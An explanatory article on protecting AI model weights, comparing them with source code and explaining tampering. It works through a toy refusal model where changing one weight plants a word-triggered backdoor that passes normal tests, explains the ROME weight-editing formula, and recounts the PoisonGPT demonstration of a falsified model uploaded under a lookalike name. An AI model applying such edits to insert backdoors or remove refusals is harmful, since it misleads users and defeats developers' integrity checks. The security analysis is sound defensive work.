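# Model Weights as a Security Asset: The Comparison with Source Code and the Effects of Tampering

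## What model weights are and how they determine what a model does

Model weights, also commonly called parameters, are the numbers that a neural network learns during training and then uses to compute its outputs. A large language model like those behind ChatGPT has billions of them, and changing them can affect which questions the model answers, how well it writes code and whether it refuses a dangerous request. The *Glossary* of NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, uses the definition in a 2023 executive order, which describes weights as "numerical parameters" that help determine a model's output in response to an input.

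Software companies guard their source code because anyone who can rewrite it can change what the program does. Google's *SAIF risk map components*, part of the company's Secure AI Framework, says that an attack on a model's weights can do as much damage as an attack on a traditional program's code, because in AI, training data does part of the job that code once did. Judging that claim requires knowing how a model uses its weights, which are a list of numbers, to produce an answer or a refusal.

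### The forward calculation

A neural network consists of many small units that people call neurons. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, trace the name to a simplified model of the biological neuron that McCulloch and Pitts published in 1943, and add that the modern use in language processing no longer draws on the biology. What remains is a short calculation. A neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with one further number (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. The course notes *Neural networks (beginning with the perceptron)* (2026) give the formula, which for two inputs comes to:

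z = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b, and output = f(z)

The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is the bias, and f is the activation function, which turns the sum into the neuron's output. Training sets the bias in the same way as the weights, and people usually count the bias as one of them.

Take a model with a single neuron and a single job, which is to decide whether to refuse a request. It receives two facts about each request: x1 is 1 if the request is harmful and 0 if not, and x2 is 1 if the request contains a certain word and 0 if not. The model computes

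s = 2·x1 + 0·x2 − 1

and refuses if s is above zero. Only four kinds of request are possible:

| Request | x1 | x2 | s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, without the word | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | Answers |
| Harmless, with the word | 0 | 1 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | Answers |
| Harmful, without the word | 1 | 0 | 2 + 0 − 1 = 1 | Refuses |
| Harmful, with the word | 1 | 1 | 2 + 0 − 1 = 1 | Refuses |

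The model refuses exactly the harmful requests. The 2 makes harmfulness count, the 0 makes the word irrelevant, and the −1 sets the threshold that the rest of the sum must exceed. No line of code contains a rule that harmful requests must be refused. The policy consists of these three numbers, so anyone able to overwrite them could change it.

A real model receives text rather than a ready-made x1, and it uses its other few billion weights to compute from that text whether the request is harmful. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, gives the example of an image model, in which the first layers may detect edges and basic shapes and deeper layers combine these into more complex patterns such as faces. A language model has to do something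 similar before a later layer can use a quantity like "this request is harmful".

Without the activation function, a stack of layers could compute nothing that a single layer couldn't. If one neuron computes 3x and the next multiplies the result by 2, the pair computes 6x, which a single neuron could have done. Applying an activation function between the layers, such as a rule that replaces every negative sum with zero, lets a deep network compute things that one weighted sum cannot. In the forward calculation, the model runs an input through all the layers in order, multiplying, adding and applying the function at each one. The model does this every time somebody uses it, and ordinary use doesn't change the weights.

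### How training sets the weights

Nobody types in the 2 and the 0. A training program finds them. It begins with weights that are no good, runs the forward calculation on an example for which it has the right answer, measures how far off the output was, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that shrinks the error. Then it takes the next example. Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper, call the measured error the loss, and describe training as the work of adjusting weights until the loss is small. The rule for one step is

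w_new = w − (learning rate) × (gradient)

Here w is the current value of one weight and w_new is its value after the step. The gradient is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly and everything else stayed the same. The minus sign therefore moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step. The teaching page *Gradient Descent* notes that the rule applies to all the weights at once.

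In this example, both of the refusal model's weights start at 0, and the bias stays at −1 to keep the arithmetic short. The target is a score of 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, and the loss is the square of the difference between score and target. The first training example is a harmful request without the word, so x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. The score is −1, the target is 1, and the loss is (−1 − 1)² = 4. For this loss, the gradient for w1 is 2 × (score − target) × x1 = 2 × (−2) × 1 = −4. The gradient for w2 uses x2 instead of x1, so it is 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, w1 moves from 0 to 0 − 0.1 × (−4) = 0.4, and w2 stays at 0. The score for this request is now −0.6, and the loss has fallen to 2.56.

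If the program repeats the step on the same example, w1 rises to 0.72, then 0.98, then 1.18. The fourth step takes w1 past 1, which raises the score above zero, and the model refuses a harmful request for the first time. After twenty steps, w1 is about 1.98 and approaching 2. Harmless requests already score −1, which is their target, so they don't change the weights. Although w1 rose gradually, the behaviour changed abruptly when w1 passed 1. The size of a change in the weights is therefore a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour changes.

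If the learning rate in this example is set to 1, w1 overshoots from 0 to 4, jumps back to 0, and repeats this forever. In large networks, training may also settle in a low place in the loss that is not the lowest. The lecture *NN I* points out that such places can exist, and compares training to looking for a valley while lost in foggy mountains.

Training has two broad stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that in pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they adjust the resulting base model, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer and penalising the others. Developers usually train a chatbot to refuse some requests at this stage. The report puts the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars,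 and the product is a set of numbers stored in a file.

### Architecture, checkpoints and what the numbers reveal

Weights are useless without the sequence of calculations they belong to, which is called the architecture. The architecture specifies how many layers the model has, what type they are, and what each one does with its inputs and weights. In the refusal model, the architecture is "multiply two inputs, add three terms, compare with zero", and it would stay the same if the weights were 7 and −3. Most leading models use the transformer architecture, whose attention mechanism gives more influence to the parts of the input most relevant to the task. Google describes a model as a pairing of code and weights, with the code defining the architecture.

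Training runs are long and machines fail, so developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals. Chaudhuri and colleagues explain that if a run fails, training can restart from the last checkpoint. A model therefore exists in many copies well before anyone releases it. NTIA counts the weights of these intermediate checkpoints as a separate type, alongside pre-trained weights and the weights of models that have had further training (fine-tuning). Google's *The New Frontier of Security* (2025) distinguishes file formats that hold only weights, such as Safetensors, from formats that add descriptive data, such as GGUF, and formats that can carry executable code.

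Anyone can work out the refusal model's policy from its three numbers, but this becomes impossible in models still far smaller than real ones. Chaudhuri and colleagues state that no human could analyse the weights of a large model to predict what it may do, and that observing the model in use covers only a small fraction of the possible inputs. Researchers do extract some information from weights, but nobody reads them as a programmer reads code.

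Different weights can also produce identical behaviour, so the weights and the behaviour are not quite the same thing. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states the condition as f(ρ(θ); x) = f(θ; x) for every input x, where f is the model, θ is its weights and ρ is a rearrangement of them. The simplest rearrangement is a change of order. Suppose the last neuron computes 5a + 3b from two neurons in the layer before it. If those two neurons swap places, and the 5 and the 3 swap with them, the last neuron computes 3b + 5a. The stored list of numbers is different, but the output is the same, so no user could notice the change. A layer of ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways.

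Rounding has a similar, though weaker, effect. Developers often shrink a finished model by converting its weights to less precise numbers, a process called quantization. Chaudhuri and colleagues write that the loss of precision is too small to make the model mispredict. That is too strong as a general rule, because rounding can change the prediction for an input whose score is close to a threshold. Still, a weight file can lose much of its precision without obvious harm. Two models with the same weights and architecture therefore perform the same calculation, but if their weights differ, it takes a test to show whether they behave differently.

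### What the weights do not decide

A model is one part of the system that chatbot users interact with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a product that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. Several of the parts around the models can change how the system behaves without any change to the weights.

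What a model does also depends on things other than its weights. Before the model can calculate anything, a tokenizer must split the text into pieces and give each one a number, and if the tokenizer doesn't match the weights, the output is nonsense. The system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the operator places ahead of the user's words, can make the same model a terse legal assistant in one product and a chatty tutor in another. Filters outside the model can block a request before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the user. Whether a command the model writes can be executed depends on the tools it is given. Computing time also matters, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes much of the recent progress to letting models generate intermediate steps before they answer.

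An attacker can change a system's replies without altering the weights. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes files in which the attackers instead used the chat template, a small script that the software applies to every prompt. Safeguards in the surrounding system are also not part of the weights, so someone who downloads the weights does not get them. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos says of open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, that the company's safeguards are "gone". This is true of outside filters, but trained refusals are part of the weights and remain until someone alters them.

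### Three things to protect, and two parties

Information security sorts its aims under confidentiality, integrity and availability. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, apply all three to AI systems.

Confidentiality means that the weights stay secret from anyone not entitled to them. Google's *Risks* recounts how Meta lost this secrecy when its Llama model leaked online and people could get it without passing Meta's licence review. The size of the weights does little to prevent theft, since ten billion weights at two bytes each make a 20-gigabyte file, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

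Integrity means that nobody has changed the weights without authorisation. Banerjee and Aarne worry in particular about a swap, in which an attacker trains a corrupted version of a model elsewhere and replaces the legitimate weights with it. Nothing has to go missing, and the corrupted model may behave normally on most requests.

Availability means that the weights can be run when people need them. For example, a denial-of-service attack that disrupts an AI data centre leaves the weights secret and intact but inaccessible. Deleting the only checkpoint of a long training run would be a more lasting loss of availability.

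A model may need only some of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The weights of an open-weight model are already public, but its users still need to know that the copy they downloaded is the one its maker published. Banerjee and Aarne think that market incentives protect availability well, because outages cost money, and that confidentiality is getting more attention, but that integrity gets too little. This view is to be expected from people arguing for more work on integrity, but their point about incentives is reasonable, because a customer notices an outage within minutes and may never notice that a model has been swapped.

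Responsibility for protecting model weights depends on who holds them. Google distinguishes model creators, who train or develop models for their own use or for others, from model consumers, who use models to build products and applications. One company can be both, for example by downloading an open-weight model, training it further and publishing the result. A consumer that uses a model through an interface never holds the weights, so it has to rely on the creator, or whoever runs the model, to keep them intact. Google advises consumers that store their own copy to consider the same storage risks as creators.

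## How weights resemble source code and how they differ

Ordinary software exists in several forms. A programmer writes source code, which other people can read. A compiler translates it into either a binary, which the processor runs directly, or bytecode, a compact form that another program, the interpreter, runs step by step. The running program also uses data and configuration settings. Security teams have colleagues review source code before accepting it, sign binaries so that users can check who made them, and limit who may change settings. The practices that suit model weights depend on which of these things weights resemble, and people have given several competing answers.

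### Source, binary, bytecode or data

In his 2017 essay *Software 2.0*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared a neural network's weights to a compiled binary. In his account, the source code is the dataset and the architecture, and training compiles the dataset into the finished network. The programmers are therefore the people who collect and label examples. On this view, altering the weights is like patching a binary, and inserting bad examples into the dataset is like editing the source code.

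Chaudhuri and colleagues make a similar comparison from the perspective of supply-chain security. They treat training as a build that takes datasets, the training framework and the architecture code as inputs and produces the model as a package. They also call models programs "similar to bytecode", because other software has to interpret them at runtime. In slides for a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, Google (2024) pairs the same terms and rates model tampering as severe as tampering with ordinary software. The harms it names are leaks and attackers running their code on the victim's machine, which some model file formats make possible. The rating therefore doesn't directly cover tampering that only changes the model's answers.

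The Open Source Initiative maintains the standard definition of open-source software, which requires a program to come with source code, meaning the form in which a programmer would prefer to modify it. For its Open Source AI Definition (2024), the organization had to decide what that form is for AI. The definition requires the weights, the code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a page of questions and answers, rejects the idea that training data is source code because people who modify a trained model don't necessarily go back to the data. It also calls comparisons between AI and software "rarely productive".

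RAND, a US research institute, warns in its guidance page *Model Manipulation* that altering weights can cause "silent misbehavior that is difficult to detect", just as altering source code introduces vulnerabilities. It rates the difficulty of such attacks as moderate and the consequences as high, though both ratings also cover theft, replacement of the whole model and changes to the architecture or configuration. The attacker needs some knowledge of how developers build models, but public model repositories and weak records of origin have made the work easier.

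These answers conflict less than they seem to, because source code serves three purposes. The compiler makes the program from it, and people read it to understand the program and edit it to change the program. For a neural network, no one thing serves all three purposes. Training makes the model from data and code, which is Karpathy's point. Developers who want to change a finished model usually start from its weights and train them further, which is the Open Source Initiative's point. Nothing a person can read shows everything the model does. An attacker can therefore change a model's behaviour through the data or the weights, and the defender has to protect both without being able to check the resulting model by reading it.

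### Programs compiled into weights

Weights can also literally hold a program. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built *Tracr*, a compiler that turns a written program into the weights of a transformer without any training. The programs are in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to what a transformer's layers can do. Tracr first lays out the program as a graph of operations and works out which values each operation can produce. It then turns each operation into a small network block, assigns the blocks to layers, stacks them, and fills in the weight matrices. Lindner and colleagues compare the intermediate language Tracr uses between program and weights to assembly language, which sits between ordinary source code and machine code.

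One program computes, at each position in a text, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the text "xacx", one layer marks each letter as 1 if it is an x and 0 otherwise, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention layer then averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Another program sorts numbers. Given 30, 10, 20, it counts how many numbers are smaller than each one (2, 0 and 1), and a later attention layer moves each number to the position that matches its count, with positions numbered from 0.

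The translation also works in reverse, at least for networks as tidy as these. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a model to recover RASP programs from Tracr's weights. It reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of the programs it produced behaved the same as the originals.

A general-purpose language model can now do the compiler's job. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, a working note from a three-day project at the Alan Turing Institute, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write a network of 20,486 weights that plays the video game Breakout, in a single reply and without running any code. Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307 in three attempts, compared with the 517 that researchers at MIT had reported. Only 815 of the weights in the MIT network were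 not zero. Goworek and colleagues then gave one of Astra's networks to Astra itself and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and asked each to translate it into Python without running the network. Both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. They also showed that the network ignores the bricks, which its score would not reveal.

Trained networks differ from those Astra writes directly. Goworek and colleagues report that a network trained on the same game uses nearly all its weights, with a median size of 0.08, whereas Astra's networks use 4% of theirs, with a median size of 10. When the researchers trained networks on three new games, Astra could tell from the weights where things were on the board but mostly missed how the game worked. Writing weights directly also works poorly when nobody can state the rules. Astra's networks for recognising handwritten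 digits averaged 50% accuracy, compared with 97% for a trained network of the same shape. So the networks that people can turn back into programs are mostly ones that somebody could have written as programs in the first place.

Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues (2026), in *Program-as-Weights*, address tasks that are hard to write as rules, such as deciding whether a message is urgent. A user describes the task in plain language, and a compiler model with 4 billion weights turns the description into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how another model behaves. In their notation,

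p = Compiler(s), and ŷ = Interpreter(p, x)

where s is the description, p is the compiled program, x is an input and ŷ is the output. The interpreter is a model with 0.6 billion weights that never changes, and Zhang and colleagues liken it to a processor or a bytecode interpreter. Each program is a 23-megabyte file with a name and a version, like a module of ordinary code. On their own test set the small model gave exactly the right output 73.78% of the time with compiled programs and 9.84% with written instructions alone. A model with 32 billion weights reached 68.70% from written instructions. On 1,618 descriptions from real users the advantage over the large model disappeared (50.68% against 51.85%), though the small one still needed about a fiftieth of the memory.

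Unlike ordinary weights, these compiled programs come with a readable statement of what they are for. *Compile by Training* (2026), which refines such adapters by further training, packages the user's original description with the weights. A reviewer can use the description to learn what the program should do, but it doesn't prove that the weights do that and nothing else. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, even compilation without tampering produced wrong answers on about a quarter of the test cases, so a wrong answer is not evidence of tampering.

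### How NIST classifies weights

In July 2024, NIST published *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), a supplement to its guidance on secure software development. The supplement groups weights with code in one task and with configuration data in another. Task PS.1.1 covers the storage of "all forms of code", and its first recommendation is that "secure code storage should include AI models, model weights, pipelines, reward models" and other elements that need protection. The supplement also adds two tasks that the original guidance didn't contain. PS.1.2 covers training data, and PS.1.3 is to "protect all model weights and configuration parameter data from unauthorized access and modification".

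Booth and colleagues describe a "blurring of traditional boundaries between system code and system data", which explains why weights are treated as both. Some of their practical advice applies to any code repository, such as giving each person and tool only the access it requires. For weights, they also suggest encryption, hashes and digital signatures, approval by several people, and environments with no network connection. They recommend monitoring integrity for all models but confidentiality only for closed ones.

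PS.1.1 recommends to "permit indirect access only to model weights" and to consider "preventing all human access" to them. Neither item would make much sense for source code, which programmers have to open to do their work. Developers train, test and run a model through other programs, so hardly anyone needs to open a weight file. The main exception is researchers who study the weights themselves. The fact that weights are unreadable helps the defender here, because a company can lock people out of them with much less disruption to their work.

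The guidance covers development but not deployment or operation, so little of it applies to weights once customers are using the model. It is also a starting point for organisations to adapt, and Booth and colleagues state that it is not a checklist.

### Property by property

| Property | Source code | Weights | Consequence for security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | People can read it | People cannot read trained weights, and tools recover only part of their meaning | Inspection can raise suspicion but cannot clear a model |
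| Comparing versions | Changed lines usually show what the change does | Ordinary training changes most of the numbers | A comparison shows that a file changed, rarely what the change does |
| Review before acceptance | A colleague can approve the change itself | A colleague can approve only the data, code and people behind it | Defenders have to control the training process |
| Reproducible rebuilding | Often gives an identical file | Rarely gives an identical file | Outsiders can seldom check a model by rebuilding it |
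| Cost of a rebuild | Usually small | Up to hundreds of millions of dollars | Clean backups are worth far more |
| Patching one fault | A few changed lines may do | More training or a direct edit, often with side effects | Every fix calls for new tests of the whole model |
| Testing | Tests, with reading as a second check | Tests, with little else to fall back on | Behaviour with a rare trigger can pass every test |
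| Recovery after compromise | Remove the bad change and keep later work | Return to a clean checkpoint or retrain | The owner may lose all training since that checkpoint |

Chuvakin (2025), in *Same same but also different*, a Google Cloud article, calls manual review of AI models impossible. Automated reading has had some success. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the weights of small language models as plain text. In all ten runs it identified a model they had poisoned during training, and in seven of ten it identified one poisoned by later training. It never found the trigger, the input that sets off the bad behaviour, or described the behaviour itself. A programmer who finds malicious lines in source code generally learns both what triggers them and what they do.

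Programmers usually review a change to a program by reading a diff, a list of the lines that differ from the last version. A diff of two weight files is easy to compute, and in a tiny model it can be just as informative. The refusal model described earlier refuses a request when 2·x1 + 0·x2 − 1 is above zero, where x1 is 1 if the request is harmful and x2 is 1 if it contains a certain word. Suppose an attacker changes the 0 to −2. A harmful request containing the word now scores 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, so the model answers it. The other three kinds of request get the same result as before. The attacker has added a backdoor triggered by the word, and it appears in the diff as a single changed number.

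The diff is easy to interpret only because x2 has a known meaning. The individual weights in a large model have no such known meanings, and one step of ordinary training changes nearly all of them, so a malicious change can look like any other update. Reordering the neurons also changes the file, but not the model's behaviour. A comparison can reliably establish that two files are identical, which is why hashes and signatures matter so much for models.

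The same difficulty makes weights harder to review than code. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, Google requires several people to review and approve code changes before the code runs in its production systems. A reviewer of new weights can check who started the training run, with which code and on which data, but can't check the change itself. Even the data is hard to review, because datasets are huge and Chaudhuri and colleagues consider a confident human review after every transformation expensive or infeasible. Booth and colleagues list code review under "human-readable code", but recommend scanning all AI models for malware, vulnerabilities and backdoors under the same policy. Scanning a file for known malware is routine, but finding a backdoor in the weights of a large model is still a research problem, so an organisation can follow the recommendation fully and still learn little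 about whether its models contain backdoors.

People can check software without reading it by rebuilding it. If an independent party compiles the published source and gets exactly the file that the company distributes, the distributed file matches its source. The Open Source Initiative gives the Linux kernel as an example of software that people can reliably rebuild, but says that even the creators of AI systems have trouble replicating a training run. One reason is that training is often, as Chaudhuri and colleagues describe it, a series of improvised steps across several systems, with no central record and with ways to add new data or code during a run. Another is that computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and many chips working in parallel don't always add in the same order. Two training runs may therefore produce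 different weights even if nobody tampered with either, so a mismatch doesn't prove tampering.

Cost would limit this check even if training were perfectly repeatable. A developer who finds a bug in a program can rebuild it with little extra effort. Few outsiders could afford to repeat a leading model's training run, and its owner would hesitate too. Booth and colleagues advise organisations to consider the time and expense of rebuilding when they plan their response to a vulnerability. The expense gives an owner who only suspects tampering a reason to keep using the model.

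A programmer can often fix a fault in source code by changing a few lines. For neural networks, Karpathy describes the usual method as adding more labelled examples of the cases that go wrong and training again. Weights can sometimes be repaired directly. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) reports that editing 131,072 of the 0.8 billion weights in a small language model, or 0.016%, raised its score on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, from 7.9% to 48.1%. Goworek and colleagues cite a critique that attributes the gain to the model no longer getting stuck in loops, and finds that the gain shrinks sharply under other settings for how the model picks its words. The repair is still useful, but narrower than one might infer from the score. *WeightBench* (2026), a test of how well language models can read, fix and write weights, concludes that they lack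 the precision to patch single issues without "catastrophic collateral damage".

Such side effects make testing more important, and weights and code are most alike in how they are tested. Booth and colleagues recommend including AI models in the same policies as executable code, with unit tests, penetration tests and attacks by a friendly team, and repeating the tests whenever someone retrains the model. But a clean result is weaker evidence for weights than for code. A programmer can list the lines that no test has run and inspect them. Neural networks put every input through the same amount of computation, without branching paths. Karpathy counts this among their strengths, but it makes testing harder because a planted behaviour doesn't sit in an unused branch that a tool could point to. Trying every input isn't practical either, because a trigger made of three pieces of text from a vocabulary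 of 50,000 has 125 trillion possible forms.

After an attack, a software team can often remove the malicious change from the source, keep the good changes that came later, and rebuild. A model's later training starts from the altered weights, so nobody can remove the attack's effects and keep the rest. The owner has to return to a checkpoint from before the attack, if it has one and knows when the attack happened. Chaudhuri and colleagues want provenance records partly so that a company can find which models to examine and retrain after an attack on a training platform. The search has to include models that other teams made by fine-tuning a compromised one. Booth and colleagues advise setting criteria in advance for when to stop using a model and when to return to an earlier version, and preparing to work without the model in the meantime.

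### Two objections

A weight file does nothing until another program loads it and does the arithmetic, just as a Python program is only text until an interpreter runs it. Python code needs protection despite this dependence, and the same reasoning applies to weights. Weights can also encode exact logic, not just vague statistical behaviour. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) describes compiling exact digital circuits into the weights of an existing language model without training, and storing them in the weights-only Safetensors format. The circuits can run in environments that forbid all other code. A rule against executable code in model files is worthwhile, but it doesn't control what the weights compute.

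The objection is right about how far the damage can reach, because the surrounding software determines what happens to a model's outputs. Even *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026), which builds one language model into the layers of another, uses an ordinary program outside the weights to route and decode the results. A chatbot with altered weights can mislead its user, but it can delete the user's files only if the software lets it run commands.

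Another objection is that the comparison understates what a thief gets. Stolen weights are the finished product of the data and computing used in training, whereas someone who steals the source code of a bank's website doesn't get the bank's customers, account data or staff to run it. A thief with the weights still needs the architecture, the tokenizer and suitable chips, but Karpathy described architectures as an increasingly standardised commodity as early as 2017. In this respect, stolen weights are closer to a stolen binary than to stolen source code.

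Weights are easier to modify than a binary because fine-tuning needs neither the original data nor the original training code. The standard public setting in *Compile by Training* adapts a small model to a new task in 100 training steps. However, a thief who has only the weights cannot repeat the original training, so building a successor from scratch would require collecting the data and paying for the computing again.

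## Changing a model by editing its stored weights

The backdoor in the refusal model came from changing one weight, the one on x2, from 0 to −2. With that change, the score is

s = 2·x1 − 2·x2 − 1

| Request | Score before | Score after | Result after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, without the word | −1 | −1 | Answers, as before |
| Harmless, with the word | −1 | −3 | Answers, as before |
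| Harmful, without the word | 1 | 1 | Refuses, as before |
| Harmful, with the word | 1 | −1 | Answers instead of refusing |

If a programmer had written the policy as code, the attacker could have made the same change by altering one line:

```
before:  refuse = harmful
after:   refuse = harmful and not has_word
```

The edit changes the scores only of requests that contain the word, because the model multiplies the altered weight by x2, which is 0 for all other requests. Someone could test a million requests without the word and get the same results as before. Harmless requests with the word already scored below zero, and the edit only lowers their scores further.

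Other edits to the same three numbers are much less targeted. Lowering the bias from −1 to −3 makes the model answer everything, because the highest possible score is then 2 − 3 = −1. Changing the 0 to 2 instead of −2 makes it refuse harmless requests that contain the word, which users would soon notice. The exact size of a well-placed change matters less, since any weight of −1 or lower on x2 creates the backdoor, although −0.9 leaves every refusal in place.

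To make such an edit, an attacker needs permission to write to the stored file, or a way to get people to use an altered copy. Duan, Bai and Yang (2026), in *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks*, distinguish tampering with a checkpoint before a program loads it from tampering with weights already in memory. They list cloud storage, shared model repositories, container images and automated delivery pipelines among the places where a stored model is exposed. Altered weights affect every later use of the model, not just one conversation as a malicious prompt does. Duan and colleagues also sort the changes into three kinds: large changes to a few weights, small changes to many weights, and changes to whole groups of related weights together. The edit to the refusal model is the smallest possible case of the first kind.

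### Changing what a layer does with one input

A large model usually represents a subject such as the Eiffel Tower as a pattern across many numbers, none of which stands for the tower alone. Someone editing the weights must therefore change how a layer responds to one pattern while affecting its response to others as little as possible.

Linear algebra provides one. Write the layer's weights as a grid W with one row for each neuron, and write the pattern as a list of numbers k. The product Wk is the list of weighted sums that the layer computes from k. If the layer should return some other list v when it receives k, the following rule makes the smallest change to W that achieves this:

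W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The vector v − Wk is the gap between the output the editor wants and the output the layer gives now. The product (v − Wk)kᵀ multiplies each number in the gap by each number in k, which produces a grid of the same shape as W. Dividing by kᵀk, the sum of the squares of the numbers in k, scales the change so that the edited layer outputs v when given k.

For example, a layer with two inputs and two neurons returns every input unchanged if its weights have the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). The editor might want the input k = (1, 0) to give v = (0, 1) instead.

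1. The current output is Wk = (1, 0), so the gap is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1).
2. The sum of squares kᵀk is 1² + 0² = 1.
3. The grid to add has the rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0).
4. The new weights W′ have the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

The new layer turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), as the editor wanted, and still turns (0, 1) into (0, 1).

The edit also changes the outputs for other inputs, in proportion to their overlap with k. For an input x, the output moves by the gap multiplied by kᵀx / kᵀk. The input (0, 1) has no overlap with (1, 0), so its output stays the same. The output for (0.1, 1) moves by a tenth of the gap, from (0.1, 1) to (0, 1.1). The output for (1, 1) moves by the whole gap, from (1, 1) to (0, 2). The side effects of the edit therefore fall on inputs that resemble the one the editor meant to change.

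Mathematicians call this a rank-one change because every row of the added grid is a multiple of the same list, k. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the rule may slightly alter all one million weights, although 2,000 numbers are enough to describe the change. An edit can therefore change every weight in a layer and still have a narrow effect on behaviour.

### ROME and the editing of facts

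In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) turned this rule into Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a method for changing a single fact in a language model.

Meng and colleagues first looked for where the model recalls facts. GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". The researchers added noise to the model's representation of the subject, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. They then repeated the noisy run, each time restoring one internal state to its value from the run without noise. Restoring a single state in a middle layer, at the last piece of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points on average. Most of that effect came from the feed-forward part of the layers, which consists of ordinary neurons,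 and little from the attention part. They concluded that these middle feed-forward layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the end of the subject's name.

ROME then treats one grid of weights in such a layer as a lookup table. The key k is the pattern that reaches the grid when the model processes the subject's name, averaged over several contexts. The value v is an output that makes the model complete the sentence with the new fact. ROME finds v through a search that also penalises changes to how the model generally describes the subject. It therefore has to run the model and compute gradients before editing the weights.

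It also changes the rule itself, in order to protect the inputs that the layer receives most often:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Here C summarises which patterns are common, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from a sample of Wikipedia text. If no pattern is more common than another, C has no effect and the refined rule is the same as the plain one. In the small example, suppose that nearly all ordinary inputs look like (1, 1). The plain rule gave that input the whole shift. With the refinement, C⁻¹k points along (1, −1), which has no overlap with (1, 1), and the new weights have the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). The input (1, 0) still becomes (0, 1), and (1, 1) stays unchanged. However, the edit now changes (0, 1), which the plain rule did not. The refinement is still an improvement if the layer rarely receives (0, 1).

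Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting false statements and checking whether the model then gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one. They ran the test on 7,500 statements with GPT-2 XL and on 2,000 with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. After the edit to GPT-J, the false answer was more probable in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% with rephrased prompts. They also tested prompts about similar subjects, for which the original answer was still correct. In GPT-J, the correct answer was more probable in 83.0% of those cases before the edits and in 78.9% afterwards. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same false statements inserted them about as reliably, but it reduced the figure for similar subjects to 10.3%.

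The drop from 83.0% to 78.9% would be expected from overlap, since similar subjects tend to have similar keys. ROME also edits only one fact at a time, and only in one direction. After a change to where the Space Needle is, the model may still name the Space Needle when someone asks for Seattle's landmark. Fifteen volunteers who compared texts found the output of models edited with ROME somewhat less fluent than that of models edited by a restrained form of fine-tuning. The method does extend beyond transformers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies it to Mamba, an alternative design, with the example of making Emmanuel Macron the president of England.

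ROME was a tool for studying how models store knowledge, but Meng and colleagues warned that people could also use direct editing to add misinformation or bias, and a demonstration of this followed in 2023.

### PoisonGPT

Huynh and Hardouin worked at Mithril Security, a company that was developing a tool for proving where models come from. In *PoisonGPT*, they describe using ROME to change one fact in GPT-J, so that the model identified Yuri Gagarin instead of Neil Armstrong as the first man to land on the moon. They then uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, which differs by one letter from EleutherAI, the research group that made GPT-J.

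The altered model's accuracy on the ToxiGen benchmark differed from the original's by 0.1 percentage points. Huynh and Hardouin concluded that benchmarks can hardly detect an edit of this kind. They are probably right, but ToxiGen is weak evidence because it concerns toxic language, and a false belief about the moon was unlikely to affect the score. A better argument is that a benchmark can contain only a tiny fraction of the facts an attacker might change. Their claim that the model stays accurate on every prompt except the target is also too strong, given the errors on similar subjects that Meng and colleagues measured.

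The fake account was easier to spot than the edit to the model. Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload under the group's real name, so the trick depended on users mistyping or misreading that name. According to the AI Incident Database, the lookalike page warned visitors that it wasn't the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but it didn't mention the false fact. Hugging Face disabled the page after the company that uploaded the model said publicly that it was malicious.

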